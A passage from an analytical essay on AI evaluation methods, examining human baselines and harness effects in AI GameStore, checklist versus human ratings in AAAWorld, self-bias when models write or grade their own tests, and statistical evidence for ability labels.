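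Two undergraduates from outside the team used the same interface to play 30 of the games and propose a variant of each. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a single platform. In the variant, the cat can go anywhere but sees only what is in its line of sight, so the player has to think about what the cat knows. The team didn't test models on these variants, but pairing each game with its variant would be a good start for separating a model's skill from its memory of a familiar game.

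### 106 newcomers

Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each played ten randomly assigned games once, for two minutes each, so each game had about 11 players. With so few players, the median score for a single game is uncertain. The range from the third-lowest to the third-highest of 11 scores contains the true median about 93% of the time, and that range can be wide. These errors largely cancel out over 100 games.

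The trial provides some evidence of playability that automatic checks cannot. The team divides each model's score by the median human score, which only works if the median is above zero, so presumably at least half the players scored something in nearly every game. (One breakdown of the results covers only 98 of the 100 games, possibly because the other two had a median of zero.) Scoring something is weak evidence of playability, though, because a game may award points just for surviving.

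The players rated the games 52.4 for fun and 59.3 for challenge, on scales from 0 to 100. Ying and colleagues conclude that the games are engaging. That seems generous for a fun rating near the middle of the scale, and the rating is hard to interpret without the same people's ratings of the original games. The argument for using popular games was that people don't keep enjoying a game in which practice makes no difference. Two minutes of paid play can't show whether people would keep enjoying these copies.

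The trial also cannot show whether practice over several sessions helps, because nobody played a game in more than one session. On the ten public games, human scores rose steadily during the two minutes, but the curves plot the best score so far, which can never fall. A player who learned nothing would produce the same rise in a game that awards points at a constant rate. A better test of the skill gradient would be to measure whether people who do well in one game also do well in their other nine. With 11 players per game, a correlation would have to be above about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance, so this test would need a larger trial.

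### How closely the copies resemble the originals

A separate study tested whether the ten public games resemble their sources. Twenty-five people each played a rebuilt game for two minutes, then watched a 30-second clip of the original and one of another game chosen at random. They rated how similar each clip was to the game they had played.

| Similarity to the rebuilt game (0–100) | Original | Different game |
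|---|---|---|
| Visuals | 79.7 | 11.5 |
| Mechanics | 85.6 | 16.8 |
| Abilities needed | 80.6 | 29.9 |

The standard errors are all below 3 points, so people clearly recognised the originals. But a randomly chosen game is an easy comparison. Someone who has just played a copy of Water Sort, a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids into separate tubes, would give a racing game low ratings even if the copy was poor. Another colour-sorting puzzle would have been a stricter comparison.

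A 30-second clip can show a game's appearance and basic moves, but not how hard the later levels are or which strategies work. If a player could solve every level of the rebuilt Water Sort by always making the first legal pour, the copy would no longer require planning, yet it would look just as similar to the clip of the original. Ying and colleagues appropriately claim only that the copies preserve a recognisable task structure, but not every detail of the design.

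The resemblance also complicates the human baseline. Every original had at least 10,000 reviews, so some of the 106 players had probably played a few of them for months, but the comparison is supposed to be between people and models with the same experience. Asking players which originals they knew would allow a separate median for newcomers.

### Scores relative to the median player

Seven models played each game three times. The team converted each result to a percentage of the human median:

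normalised score = clip(100 × model's score / median human score, 1, 10,000)

The clip function raises values below 1 to 1 and lowers values above 10,000 to 10,000. A model's overall result is the geometric mean of its 100 normalised scores, which is the hundredth root of their product.

| Model | Overall score (human median = 100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.26 | 5.93–11.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.74 | 5.50–10.68 |
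| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.49 | 5.36–10.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.07 | 5.07–9.69 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.13 | 4.44–8.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.91 | 4.26–7.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.68 | 3.39–6.41 |

These results cover all 100 games. Another table in the paper has the same label, but its geometric means cover only the ten public games, where Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 8.99.

The models' results varied widely between games, so an overall score of 8 doesn't mean that a model typically gets 8% of the human score. The models scored below 1% on 30% to 40% of the games and mostly between 10% and 30% on the others, and they beat the median person on a few easy ones. Because so many scores are below 1%, the overall score depends heavily on the lower limit of 1. If a model scores 20 in 65 games and 0 in the other 35, its geometric mean is 7.0, but it would be 3.1 if the limit were 0.1. An ordinary average would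 be 13. The model is far below 100 in every case, but the size of the gap is partly arbitrary.

The human score of 100 isn't quite comparable either, because it combines the median player of each game, who may be a different person each time. Someone who matched the median in eight games and scored nothing in the other two would get a 40 under the formula. Applying the formula to each participant's ten games would show what a typical individual scores, and the gap would probably be somewhat smaller.

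The benchmark barely separates the models. The differences among the top six are not statistically significant, and the many games in which models score near zero can't help rank them. These games can become useful once some models make progress on them.

All seven models date from 2025. The scores in the table therefore probably understate what current models can do.

A model's score relative to humans also depends on which people it is compared with. *GameWorld* (2026) is a benchmark with 170 tasks in 34 games. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a novice scored 64.1 and an expert 82.6 on one of its two measures. A model that scored 60 would reach 94% of the novice's score but only 73% of the expert's. *ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions that models and people need, and it originally used the second-best person on each level as its standard.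 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, announced in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it would switch to more typical play, because one lucky run could set the standard for a level.

Human play can also bias the choice of environments. *ARC-AGI-3* has ten members of the public try each environment and keeps only environments that pass an "easy for humans" bar. This removes puzzles that nobody can solve, but it also favours environments where people beat models, much as AutoEnv's filter favours the model its designers expected to win. The resulting benchmark can show that some tasks are easy for people and hard for models, but not how common such tasks are.

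### Whether the harness explains the gap

The people in AI GameStore saw the game at 60 frames per second and could react at any moment. The models answer too slowly for that, so the harness pauses the game after every second of play. It sends the model a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, and the notes the model wrote for itself earlier. The model replies with its key presses for the next second, divided into five segments of 0.2 seconds. After 120 replies, it has had two minutes of game time, the same as a person.

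This arrangement gives the models much more time to think. They took 12 to 18 times as long as people, and a person who stops to think in a fast game loses game time. But the models have to commit to a whole second of play without seeing what happens. In Flappy Bird, where the player flaps a bird's wings to steer between barriers, a model that mistimes a flap may hit a barrier before it sees the next screenshot, while a person can correct the mistake at once.

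To find out whether slow reactions explain the low scores, Ying and colleagues looked separately at games that need little fast coordination, those rated 2 or less on a scale from 0 to 5. The models scored between 5.9 and 8.2 on these, about the same as on all the games, so they do badly even where timing matters little. But the harness may still lower their scores in fast games, since slow games may be hard for a different reason, such as planning, and the two averages could be similar by coincidence. The cutoff of 2 also includes games in which the player has to react to something. Using only games rated 0, where timing makes no difference, would be a cleaner test.

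Some of the published mistakes have little to do with speed. In the copy of Water Sort, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour liquid onto a different colour, which the rules forbid, and sometimes described a half-full tube as empty. In the copy of Angry Birds, it often fired the birds horizontally, ignoring gravity, or even away from the targets. Misreading the tube is especially relevant to validity, because a model that misreads the screen will fail a planning puzzle however well it plans, so its low score would partly measure vision.

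*GameWorld* also pauses while the model generates its response, but it takes one command at a time, usually lasting 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. Its agents still scored below both the novice and the expert, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* notes that they often made progress without reaching the goal. The games differ, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that shorter blind periods wouldn't be enough to bring models of that generation up to human scores.

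Ying and colleagues also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the ten public games with the same 120 steps. It scored 12.46, compared with 5.91 for Claude Opus 4.5 in the standard harness. They take this as a sign that a better harness can change the result considerably. But Claude Code ran on a newer model, Opus 4.6, so the model, the harness or both could explain the improvement. Running Opus 4.6 in the standard harness would separate the two effects. Claude Code also used about 60% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Scores from only ten games are also imprecise, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.06 to 16.90. Even with the improvement, Claude Code's score was only about an eighth of the human median.

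### Players and a checklist disagree

People improved the AI GameStore games through feedback, but an automatic report would be cheaper. *AAAWorld* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared human feedback with an automatic report. In this benchmark, models build games instead of playing them. A prompt names a commercial game and asks for an original browser game that borrows its core mechanics.

Raters read about the commercial game and watch a video of it, then play the generated game before rating it from 0 to 100 relative to the commercial one. A rating below 50 means clearly worse than similar games. They also grade the generated game's stability, playability, visual quality and feedback to the player's actions. The team selected 63 raters from over 1,000 volunteers through interviews and trial sessions, and didn't tell them which model had made each game. After removing outliers, the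 team had 11,794 ratings of 979 playable versions, with at least ten per version. Raters played for a median of 73 seconds per session.

Averaging many ratings was essential. With about 12 raters per version, roughly 73% of the variation in average ratings reflects real differences between versions, compared with only about 18% for a single rater. One person can still notice a button that doesn't work, but these figures are a reason not to rely on one person's opinion of whether a game is good. AI GameStore's repair loop apparently did rely on one person's opinion.

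For the automatic score, an agent running GPT-6 Astra opened each game in a browser. A game that didn't load or couldn't start scored zero. The agent checked the others against a list of 41 items, such as whether keys respond and whether the game can restart. The playable versions averaged 84.8 on this checklist but only 39.9 when people scored them. The correlation between the two scores was 0.17, and only 0.03 among the 715 versions that scored at least 80 on the checklist.

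Correcting for noise in the human ratings would raise the correlation only from 0.17 to about 0.20, so noise can't explain why it is so weak. Part of the reason is that Zhou and colleagues left out the 31 versions that failed to start, which the checklist is best at catching. Another is that the checklist tests whether a game functions, while the raters judged how good it was. Playability influenced the overall ratings more than looks did, so the checklist seems to miss things that matter in a test, even if the test's designer doesn't care about graphics.

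Human ratings and checklist scores can disagree about which model builds better games. On the 30 easiest tasks, people rated GPT-6 Astra's games 46.6 and Claude Opus 5.5's 40.9, while their checklist scores were 82.0 and 86.8. On 15 harder tasks, people preferred Opus 5.5's games to Astra's. The highest average rating on those tasks was 48.1, for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, so even the best generator's first attempts were, on average, clearly worse than similar commercial games.

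### What each kind of feedback does to a game

For the same 15 tasks, GPT-6 Astra made one game per task in each of two coding tools, Codex and OpenCode, for a total of 30 starting games. It then revised each game three times under each of four kinds of feedback, which produced 360 revised versions. The table shows the average change from the first version to the last.

| Feedback | Human rating | Checklist score |
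|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions, the same for every game | −0.25 | +2.30 |
| Checklist report | −3.35 | +3.97 |
| Notes from experienced developers | +3.21 | +2.51 |
| Players' ratings and comments | +5.06 | +2.93 |

The checklist report raised the checklist score most and made the games worse for people. A checklist can miss a serious fault, such as the reversed steering in one racing game, which the model corrected after players' feedback. The checklist's four keyboard items check that the keys respond, that different keys do different things, that releasing a key stops its effect, and that the game receives key presses at all. A car that turns left when the player presses right can pass all four. In a test of driving or planning, such a fault would penalise the models that understood the instructions.

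The checklist reports also seem to have steered the model away from weaknesses it would otherwise have fixed. The 30 starting games each had four grades, and 32 of the 120 grades were below B. After three rounds of fixed instructions, 24 of the 32 had reached B or better, compared with 29 after players' feedback and only 7 after checklist reports. Some weak grades would have risen by chance, but that applies to every kind of feedback.

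The advantage of players' feedback is probably smaller than it first appears. Games revised with it scored 8.9 points higher than those revised with checklist reports under Codex, and 7.9 points higher under OpenCode. But 159 of the 420 final ratings of these games came from people who had given feedback on an earlier version. They didn't know which kind of feedback the model had received, but someone who had complained about the steering might well notice and reward the repair. When Zhou and colleagues excluded these people, the lead fell to 3.7 points under Codex and 5.0 under OpenCode. In a separate check that used medians and corrected for lenient and strict raters, the lead was 7.3 points under Codex and 4.0 under OpenCode, and the OpenCode lead was no longer statistically significant. Players' feedback is still very likely better than the checklist reports, but 15 tasks are too few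 to show clearly by how much.

Since human players are expensive, the team also trained a model to predict their ratings from 16 images of a person's play. On games from tasks it hadn't seen in training, its predictions were off by 7.5 points on average, compared with 24.8 for GPT-6 Astra without special training. But it ranked the games hardly any better. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.383, compared with 0.381 for GPT-6 Astra. Training seems mainly to have adjusted the model's scores to match how strictly people rate, which doesn't help an evaluator who needs to pick the better of two games.

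## Comparing machine-written tests with human-written ones

Before letting a language model write a test, an evaluator wants to know what people would have written from the same instructions, and whether both versions would lead to the same conclusions. Environments take people a long time to build, so most controlled comparisons so far use written questions, which are quick enough to produce that researchers can make both versions and give them to the same models.

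### The same guidelines, two kinds of author

For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two respected reading tests. One, CondaQA, tests whether a model understands negation. In one example, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except for a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. Edited versions of a passage reword the negation, remove it or change what it applies to, for example so that the guitar burns too. A model that only matches keywords will probably get some versions wrong. The other, DROP, requires reasoning about quantities, such as counting and subtraction, and some of its questions have a second version with an extra step.

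The instructions for the original human writers worked badly as prompts, so the team wrote new ones. The final pipeline had GPT-4-Turbo write eight questions for each passage and kept the first one that passed a series of filters. In samples of about 100 questions each, one researcher judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. The final DROP prompt had produced 16 valid questions out of 16 in an earlier trial, so here too small checks can overstate how often a generator's questions are valid.

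Sixteen language researchers and doctoral students then compared human-written with machine-written items and chose the one that followed the guidelines better. Overall, the two seem about equally good. Across all 188 comparisons of questions and edits, the published percentages imply about 56 wins for the machine-written items, 50 for the human-written ones and 82 ties, after correcting one apparent misprint. Gill and colleagues report that the judges generally preferred the machine-written edits. This preference is clearest among machine-written items that both the judge and one of the authors considered valid. For edits that change what the negation applies to, for instance, the machine-written version won 58% of these comparisons and lost 21%. But this selection removes invalid machine-written items and keeps invalid human-written ones. The judges called many human-written items invalid,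 including about two in five of the CondaQA questions.

### Valid but easier

Five models took the machine-written and human-written versions of each test. For CondaQA, the table shows how often a model answered a question correctly for all four versions of its passage. The DROP score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the words in a model's answer match the reference answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, machine-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, machine-written |
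|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5% | 45.5% | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2% | 36.4% | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5% | 38.6% | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The machine-written tests were mostly easier. On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the machine-written version. On CondaQA, three of the five models scored higher, and all five did at least slightly better on the unedited passages alone.

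The real gap on DROP is probably smaller, however. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on this sample of human-written questions but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the whole DROP test, so the sample was unusually hard. It scored 84.8 on the machine-written questions, so they were about as hard for it as DROP in general. The team also removed machine-written questions if fewer than two of three people agreed on the answer, and such questions are often harder.

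Llama-3.3-70B came first on the human-written version of CondaQA and last on the machine-written version. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. But each CondaQA score comes from fewer than 50 questions, and Llama's lead over o3-mini on the human-written version is about four questions, so some of the reversal could be chance. On DROP, the five models ranked in the same order on both versions.

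### What the guidelines leave out

An item can meet every guideline and still make the test worse, because guidelines mostly rule out errors and don't specify what makes an item hard. People interpret the same instructions slightly differently and add their own touches, which makes their items less tidy but more varied. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the machine-written ones 18. Filters may make the problem worse by favouring items that meet the guidelines in an obvious way. Gill and colleagues also suspect that their prompts, which led GPT-4-Turbo through the task in small steps, produced questions that a model can answer in the same steps.

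The same thing could easily happen in Orchard. Suppose the guidelines require that players can complete each level and that the best route skips the nearest tree. A generator could meet both requirements with a hundred levels that all use the same trap, a poor tree near the gate and a rich one further away. Every level would pass inspection, but a player could get full marks by always skipping the nearest tree. People designing levels would probably vary the trap. Reading the levels one at a time may not reveal the fault, because it lies in the set as a whole. However, a program that uses the shortcut would score much higher on the machine-written set than on the human-written one.

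The size of the difficulty gap is unlikely to carry over to environments, where difficulty also depends on the number of steps and the strength of any opponent. GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model, and newer ones can write harder problems. In *MathDuels* (2026), models write mathematics problems for one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest author, and the other models solved an average of 62.9% of its problems. But about 39% of all valid problems were so easy that every model other than the author solved them. The best solver didn't rank first overall, because the ranking also counted writing hard problems. Evaluators can't assume that the model with the highest test scores will also write the hardest test.

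### Models that take their own tests

A test may also favour the model that wrote it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, call this self-bias and measure it against a human-written test of the same subject:

self-bias = (model's score / group average) on its own test − (model's score / group average) on the human-written test

Dividing a model's score by the group's average adjusts for differences in difficulty between the tests. Suppose a model scores 60% on a human-written test where the group averages 50%, a ratio of 1.2. On the test it wrote, the model scores 78% and the group averages 60%, a ratio of 1.3. Its self-bias is the difference between the two ratios, 0.1.

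Seven models each wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, and all seven took every test. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The figure for any single model is less reliable because the human-written tests are public, and a model that has memorised some of their questions will do relatively badly on every new test, whoever wrote it. These distortions should roughly cancel in the averages because each model is compared with the same group of seven.

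Yuan and colleagues then had a model do one part of the test-writing at a time. Its advantage was 0.021 when it only reworded human-written mathematics questions, 0.025 when it supplied the questions but not the wording or the answers, and 0.092 when it only supplied the answer key for human-written questions. A model that makes a mistake in the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and is then marked correct. OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators in part of this work, so the exact figures partly depend on its judgements, but the answer key was by far the largest source of bias in both subjects.

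A translation test has no simple answer key, so a model may grade the answers as well. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Aymara and Bemba. All three then translated the texts into English, and the team ranked the translations from 1 (best) to 3. For each model, the team took its rank on its own test and subtracted its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means that a model's own test favours it.

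| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts; a separate program graded | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Graded translations of human-written texts | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Wrote the texts and graded | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Each model ranked itself first when it both wrote the test and did the grading. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Adding the grading did increase the bias for all three models, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed less bias when they did both jobs than when they only graded. Only Claude showed more bias doing both jobs than doing either one alone, though the texts were different, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

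The writing bias seems to come from repetitive texts. Models are weak in Aymara and Bemba, so their texts reuse a few patterns. These patterns differ between models, and each model may perform best on texts with its own patterns. About 22% of Gemini's texts broke down into repeated phrases. When the models wrote and graded ordinary chat questions in English and Korean, most of the bias disappeared, though GPT-4.1 still showed some bias towards itself.

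### Remedies

Yuan and colleagues had the generators pool their topic lists and reword one another's questions, and gave them one another's answers before they settled the answer key. In mathematics, this reduced average self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing questions from several generators into one test reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with the mixture reduced it to 0.014. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

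Most of the improvement came from mixing questions written by different models, which mainly dilutes each model's advantage on its own questions. If seven models each write a seventh of the questions, each has an advantage on only a seventh of the test, and these advantages roughly cancel out. A new model that wrote none of the questions has no such advantage, so it starts slightly behind. The stricter solution is to leave out a model's own questions when scoring it, as *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026) does with eight models that wrote questions about Chinese online comments. Models then take slightly different tests, so the evaluator also has to correct for how hard each model's questions are.

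Xu and colleagues tried keeping only the least repetitive quarter of each model's texts. GPT-4.1's writing bias was −0.20 on these texts, compared with −0.30 on the most repetitive quarter, and Claude's disappeared. When GPT-4.1 also graded the translations, the filter made almost no difference to its bias.

When code decides whether a model succeeds, no model can favour its own work while grading. But this code, the verifier, also serves as an answer key, so the self-bias that comes from wrong answer keys could remain largely unchanged. Repetitive language, another source of self-bias, probably matters less when the rules are in English.

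Environments also add a source of bias that the text studies don't cover, because some pipelines keep a task only if an agent has solved it. Suppose two equally good models can each solve 60% of new tasks, but not the same ones. If each model wrote a test and dropped the tasks it couldn't solve, it would score 100% on its own test and the other model would score less.

### Separating authorship from ability

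The model o1 wrote the games in gg-bench and scored highest on them, four points ahead of DeepSeek-R1, though their intervals overlap. The lead could reflect ability, self-bias or chance, and further analysis of o1's games alone cannot separate the first two. Testing both models on a second set of games, written by DeepSeek-R1, would help. Another four-point lead for o1 would suggest ability, while a four-point lead for DeepSeek-R1 would suggest that models do better on games they wrote. AI GameStore has the same limitation, since only Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its games.

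With more models, every model writes a test and every model takes all of them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, gives a simple way to analyse such a table:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ·[i = j] + e_ij

Applied to tests, y_ij is the score of model j on the test written by model i, μ is the overall level, a_i is how easy model i's test is, and b_j is how able model j is. The bracket is 1 when a model takes its own test and 0 otherwise, so γ is the advantage a model has on its own test, and e_ij is noise. If every author takes every test, γ is the average score of models on their own tests minus the average of all the other scores. To check whether chance could explain this advantage, the evaluator shuffles which model is credited with which test and counts how often the resulting γ is at least as large as the original.

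In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind. Three models each wrote 65 mathematics questions based on recent research papers, and four models tried each question twice.

| Solver | Questions by GPT-6.1 Sol | Questions by Claude Opus 5.5 | Questions by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.1% | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.8% | 82.3% | 70.8% |
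| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.2% | 72.3% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.5% | 60.8% | 47.7% |

The four models rank in the same order in every column. For the three models that wrote questions, γ is −4.7 points, so if anything they did worse on their own questions. Much of that comes from Gemini, whose lowest score was on its own questions. Nobody reviewed the questions, but faulty ones can't explain most of Gemini's failures, because GPT-6.1 Sol matched the reference answer 89% of the time on the same set. The three question-writing models can be paired with the three tests in only six ways, so even a perfect pattern of self-bias would have a p-value of 1/6. The experiment is good evidence against models having a large advantage on their own questions, but it could easily miss a small one.

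Other results are similar. In *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024), the scores of three older models on one another's questions give a γ of about −2 points. In *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of software versioning rules, no model did significantly better on questions from its own company's models, and Gemini did significantly worse on questions from Google's models. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), none of four model families came first on the test it had generated.

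The answer key could explain why these findings seem to contradict those of Yuan and colleagues. Dekoninck and colleagues took their answers from published papers, and *SemVerBench* used a program to compute them, so mistakes by the model that wrote the test were much less likely to end up in the key. For environments, this suggests that an independent verifier would do more to prevent self-bias than rewording the instructions.

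### A test with tools and several authors

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying environments. Its tasks require an agent to use online tools such as databases and web services. To make each task, one model worked towards a goal using live tools, and a model from another family turned the successful run into a task description and a list of results that any solution must produce. Twenty-four models tried 750 tasks written by models from many families.

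The 17 models whose families had written some of the tasks had an average advantage of only 0.5 points on their own family's tasks, but individual gaps ranged from −19 to +28 points. GLM-5.1, one of the leading models, solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest. When Kamiński and colleagues excluded each model's own-family tasks, GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third, but the ranking otherwise hardly changed.

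These gaps alone don't measure self-bias, because they compare different tasks. GLM's tasks may have been easier for every model, and Claude Haiku 4.5's gap of −18.5 points may mean that Anthropic's models wrote hard tasks. The formula above would separate self-bias from task difficulty, but it needs every model's score on every family's tasks.

The scoring could also give models that write tests a real advantage. To treat all models alike, the harness replays recorded tool results instead of calling live tools, so an agent gets an error if it takes a route missing from the recording. In a check of one model's results, people would have passed about half of the runs the scorer failed. A model that tends to work like the one that made the recording would lose fewer points this way. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't have several model families turn the same runs into tasks,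 which would have shown how much the choice of author model matters.

### An experiment for generated environments

A proper experiment could have eight models from four companies and a few human designers each write one game for each of the same 40 themes. All eight models would then play every game in the same harness. At AutoEnv's average cost, the 320 machine-written games would come to about $1,300 in model fees. The human-written games and the play would probably cost much more. Programs or people should filter the games, because keeping only those their author can win would introduce the bias the experiment is meant to measure. Including two models from each company would make it possible to distinguish an advantage on a model's own games from an advantage on games written by any of its company's models.

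The human-written games are included to detect an advantage that all models share. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models strongly preferred machine-written product descriptions, and each chose GPT-4's at least 77% of the time. But a model's preference for its own text over other models' text was only 1.9 percentage points across the three kinds of description, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Machine-written games could likewise suit all models, although choosing a text is different from solving a task. In that case γ would be zero, but the models would still look better than they should compared with people. Detecting this would require people to play both kinds of game as well.

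Adding models improves a study's chance of detecting a difference more than adding trials does. In Żatuchin's calculations, a study with five models and 200 trials for each pairing has a 66% chance of detecting an advantage of 5 percentage points. Raising the number of trials to 3,000 only increases this to 85%, while using eight models with 200 trials gives 86%. More trials of the same pairing help less because some pairings of author and player differ for reasons unrelated to authorship, and repeating a pairing doesn't average these differences out. Treating every trial as independent would therefore exaggerate the evidence. In Żatuchin's data, doing so turns a p-value of 0.14 into a result almost four standard errors from zero.

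If models did have an advantage on games they had written, the next step would be to replace one part of each game at a time. A second model could first reword the rulebook without changing the rules, and a third could then write a new verifier from the rulebook alone. If the advantage disappeared only with the new verifier, the models had probably been getting credit for their own misreadings of the rules.

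## Statistical evidence that scores reflect the named abilities

An independent verifier can prevent a model from getting credit for its own misreadings, but it can't show that a game tests planning rather than visual perception. Ying and colleagues break down AI GameStore scores by ability and report that models struggle most with games that require memory, planning and learning how an unfamiliar world works. Supporting this claim requires evidence that the "planning" games require planning and that scores on them follow the patterns expected of planning scores.

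### Rating what each game demands

Three of the paper's authors rated all 100 games on seven scales from 0 to 5. The scales cover visual processing, spatial-temporal coordination (precise, well-timed movement), memory, planning, world-model learning (working out hidden rules by experiment), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each level has a description, usually with an example. This is the planning scale:

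| Level | What the game demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thinking ahead brings no advantage | Whack-a-Mole |
| 1 | One step ahead | Avoiding a slow projectile |
| 2 | Two or three steps towards one goal | Setting up a single jump in checkers |
| 3 | Several steps, with a few outcomes to compare | Water Sort |
| 4 | Many moves, with many branches | High-level chess |
| 5 | Several goals at once, under uncertainty | Grand strategy games |

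The original Orchard level would probably get a 3, because the picker has to compare a few complete routes.

The raters worked independently before they discussed their disagreements. Ying and colleagues measured their initial agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between raters, and D_e is the average expected if the ratings were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.81 overall and ranged from 0.56 to 0.84 for individual abilities. As a rule of thumb, Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 and allows tentative conclusions from 0.667, so at least one scale is below even the lower threshold, though the paper doesn't identify which.

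The overall alpha may also overstate how much raters agree about individual games. Games average 2.23 for visual processing and 0.20 for memory, and such differences between scales account for about a third of the variation across all ratings. If the overall alpha pools the seven scales, raters who agreed only on which abilities games usually need would still reach about 0.3.

High agreement among raters shows that they understood the scales in the same way, but they could all be wrong about a game. They also rated games as people play them, but the harness changes some games for a model. Because AI GameStore pauses the game after every second, a model playing Flappy Bird doesn't need quick reactions. It has to predict where the bird will be during the next second, which is closer to physical reasoning than to coordination.

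### Agreement with outside tests

Ying and colleagues then checked whether the models that did best on, say, the planning games also did best on an established planning test. For each ability, they compared the two rankings of their seven models using Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models.

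| Ability | Outside benchmark | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Physical reasoning | PIQA, questions about everyday physics | 0.90 |
| Visual processing | MMMU, university-level questions with images | 0.89 |
| Social reasoning | MMToM-QA, questions about what people believe and want | 0.82 |
| Planning | Blocksworld, puzzles about stacking blocks | 0.82 |
| Memory | BABILong, facts scattered through long texts | 0.70 |
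| World-model learning | ARC-AGI-1, puzzles with coloured grids | 0.66 |

They left out coordination because they found no static benchmark that measures real-time control.

With seven models, two unrelated rankings will correlate at 0.79 or more, in either direction, about 5% of the time. Four of the six correlations reach this threshold. The two that do not are for memory and world-model learning, two of the three abilities that Ying and colleagues name as the models' main weaknesses. Even the correlations that reach it are imprecise, since the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.82 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.97. None of the six would reach a threshold corrected for making six comparisons. Ying and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

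The correlations may be based on fewer than seven models. Seven models without ties could not produce values of 0.66, 0.70 and 0.90. Either ties or missing scores on the outside benchmarks could explain these values. With only five models, even a correlation of 0.90 would not be statistically significant.

### Seven abilities or one

The overall AI GameStore ranking correlates at 0.94 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This is good evidence that the ranking isn't mostly noise, even though the differences among the top six models are too small to be significant. But it raises a problem for the seven ability labels. If a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at everything, the "planning" games will correlate with Blocksworld even if they require no planning.

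The standard way to check whether scores reflect a named ability comes from a 1959 paper by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, which *Measuring what Matters* cites. A test should correlate with other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of different things (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations into one table. For example, two planning tests in different formats should correlate more strongly than a planning test and a memory test that share a format.

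AI GameStore has six abilities and six outside benchmarks, which give 36 correlations, but it reports only the six where the labels match. Calculating the other 30 would require no new experiments and would show whether the planning games correlate more strongly with Blocksworld than with an unmatched benchmark such as PIQA. However, seven models are too few to answer this reliably. If the planning games correlated at 0.82 with Blocksworld and 0.70 with BABILong, and the two benchmarks correlated at 0.80 with each other, it would take about 40 models for the difference between 0.82 and 0.70 to be statistically significant.

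A partial correlation offers a quicker check. It estimates how strongly the planning games (p) and Blocksworld (b) would correlate among models with the same general score (g):

r_pb·g = (r_pb − r_pg · r_bg) / √((1 − r_pg²)(1 − r_bg²))

If the planning games correlated at 0.90 with the general index and Blocksworld at 0.85, controlling for the index would reduce the correlation between the games and Blocksworld from 0.82 to 0.24.

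The other results in the appendix don't establish separate abilities either. Models averaged 3.6% of the human median on the four games dominated by planning and 15.5% on the 17 dominated by visual processing. The planning games were harder for models, but this could be for another reason, such as more complicated rules. Models also did much worse on games that demand several abilities at once. Ying and colleagues conclude that success requires integrating those abilities, but scores could fall even if models had no special difficulty combining them. For example, a model with an independent 50% chance of coping with each demand would cope with a single demand half the time and with three demands an eighth of the time.

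A regression on all seven ratings could in principle estimate the effect of each demand while holding the others constant. Ying and colleagues found that this regression wasn't robust, because there were only 100 games and some abilities hardly appeared in them.

### What the hundred games cover

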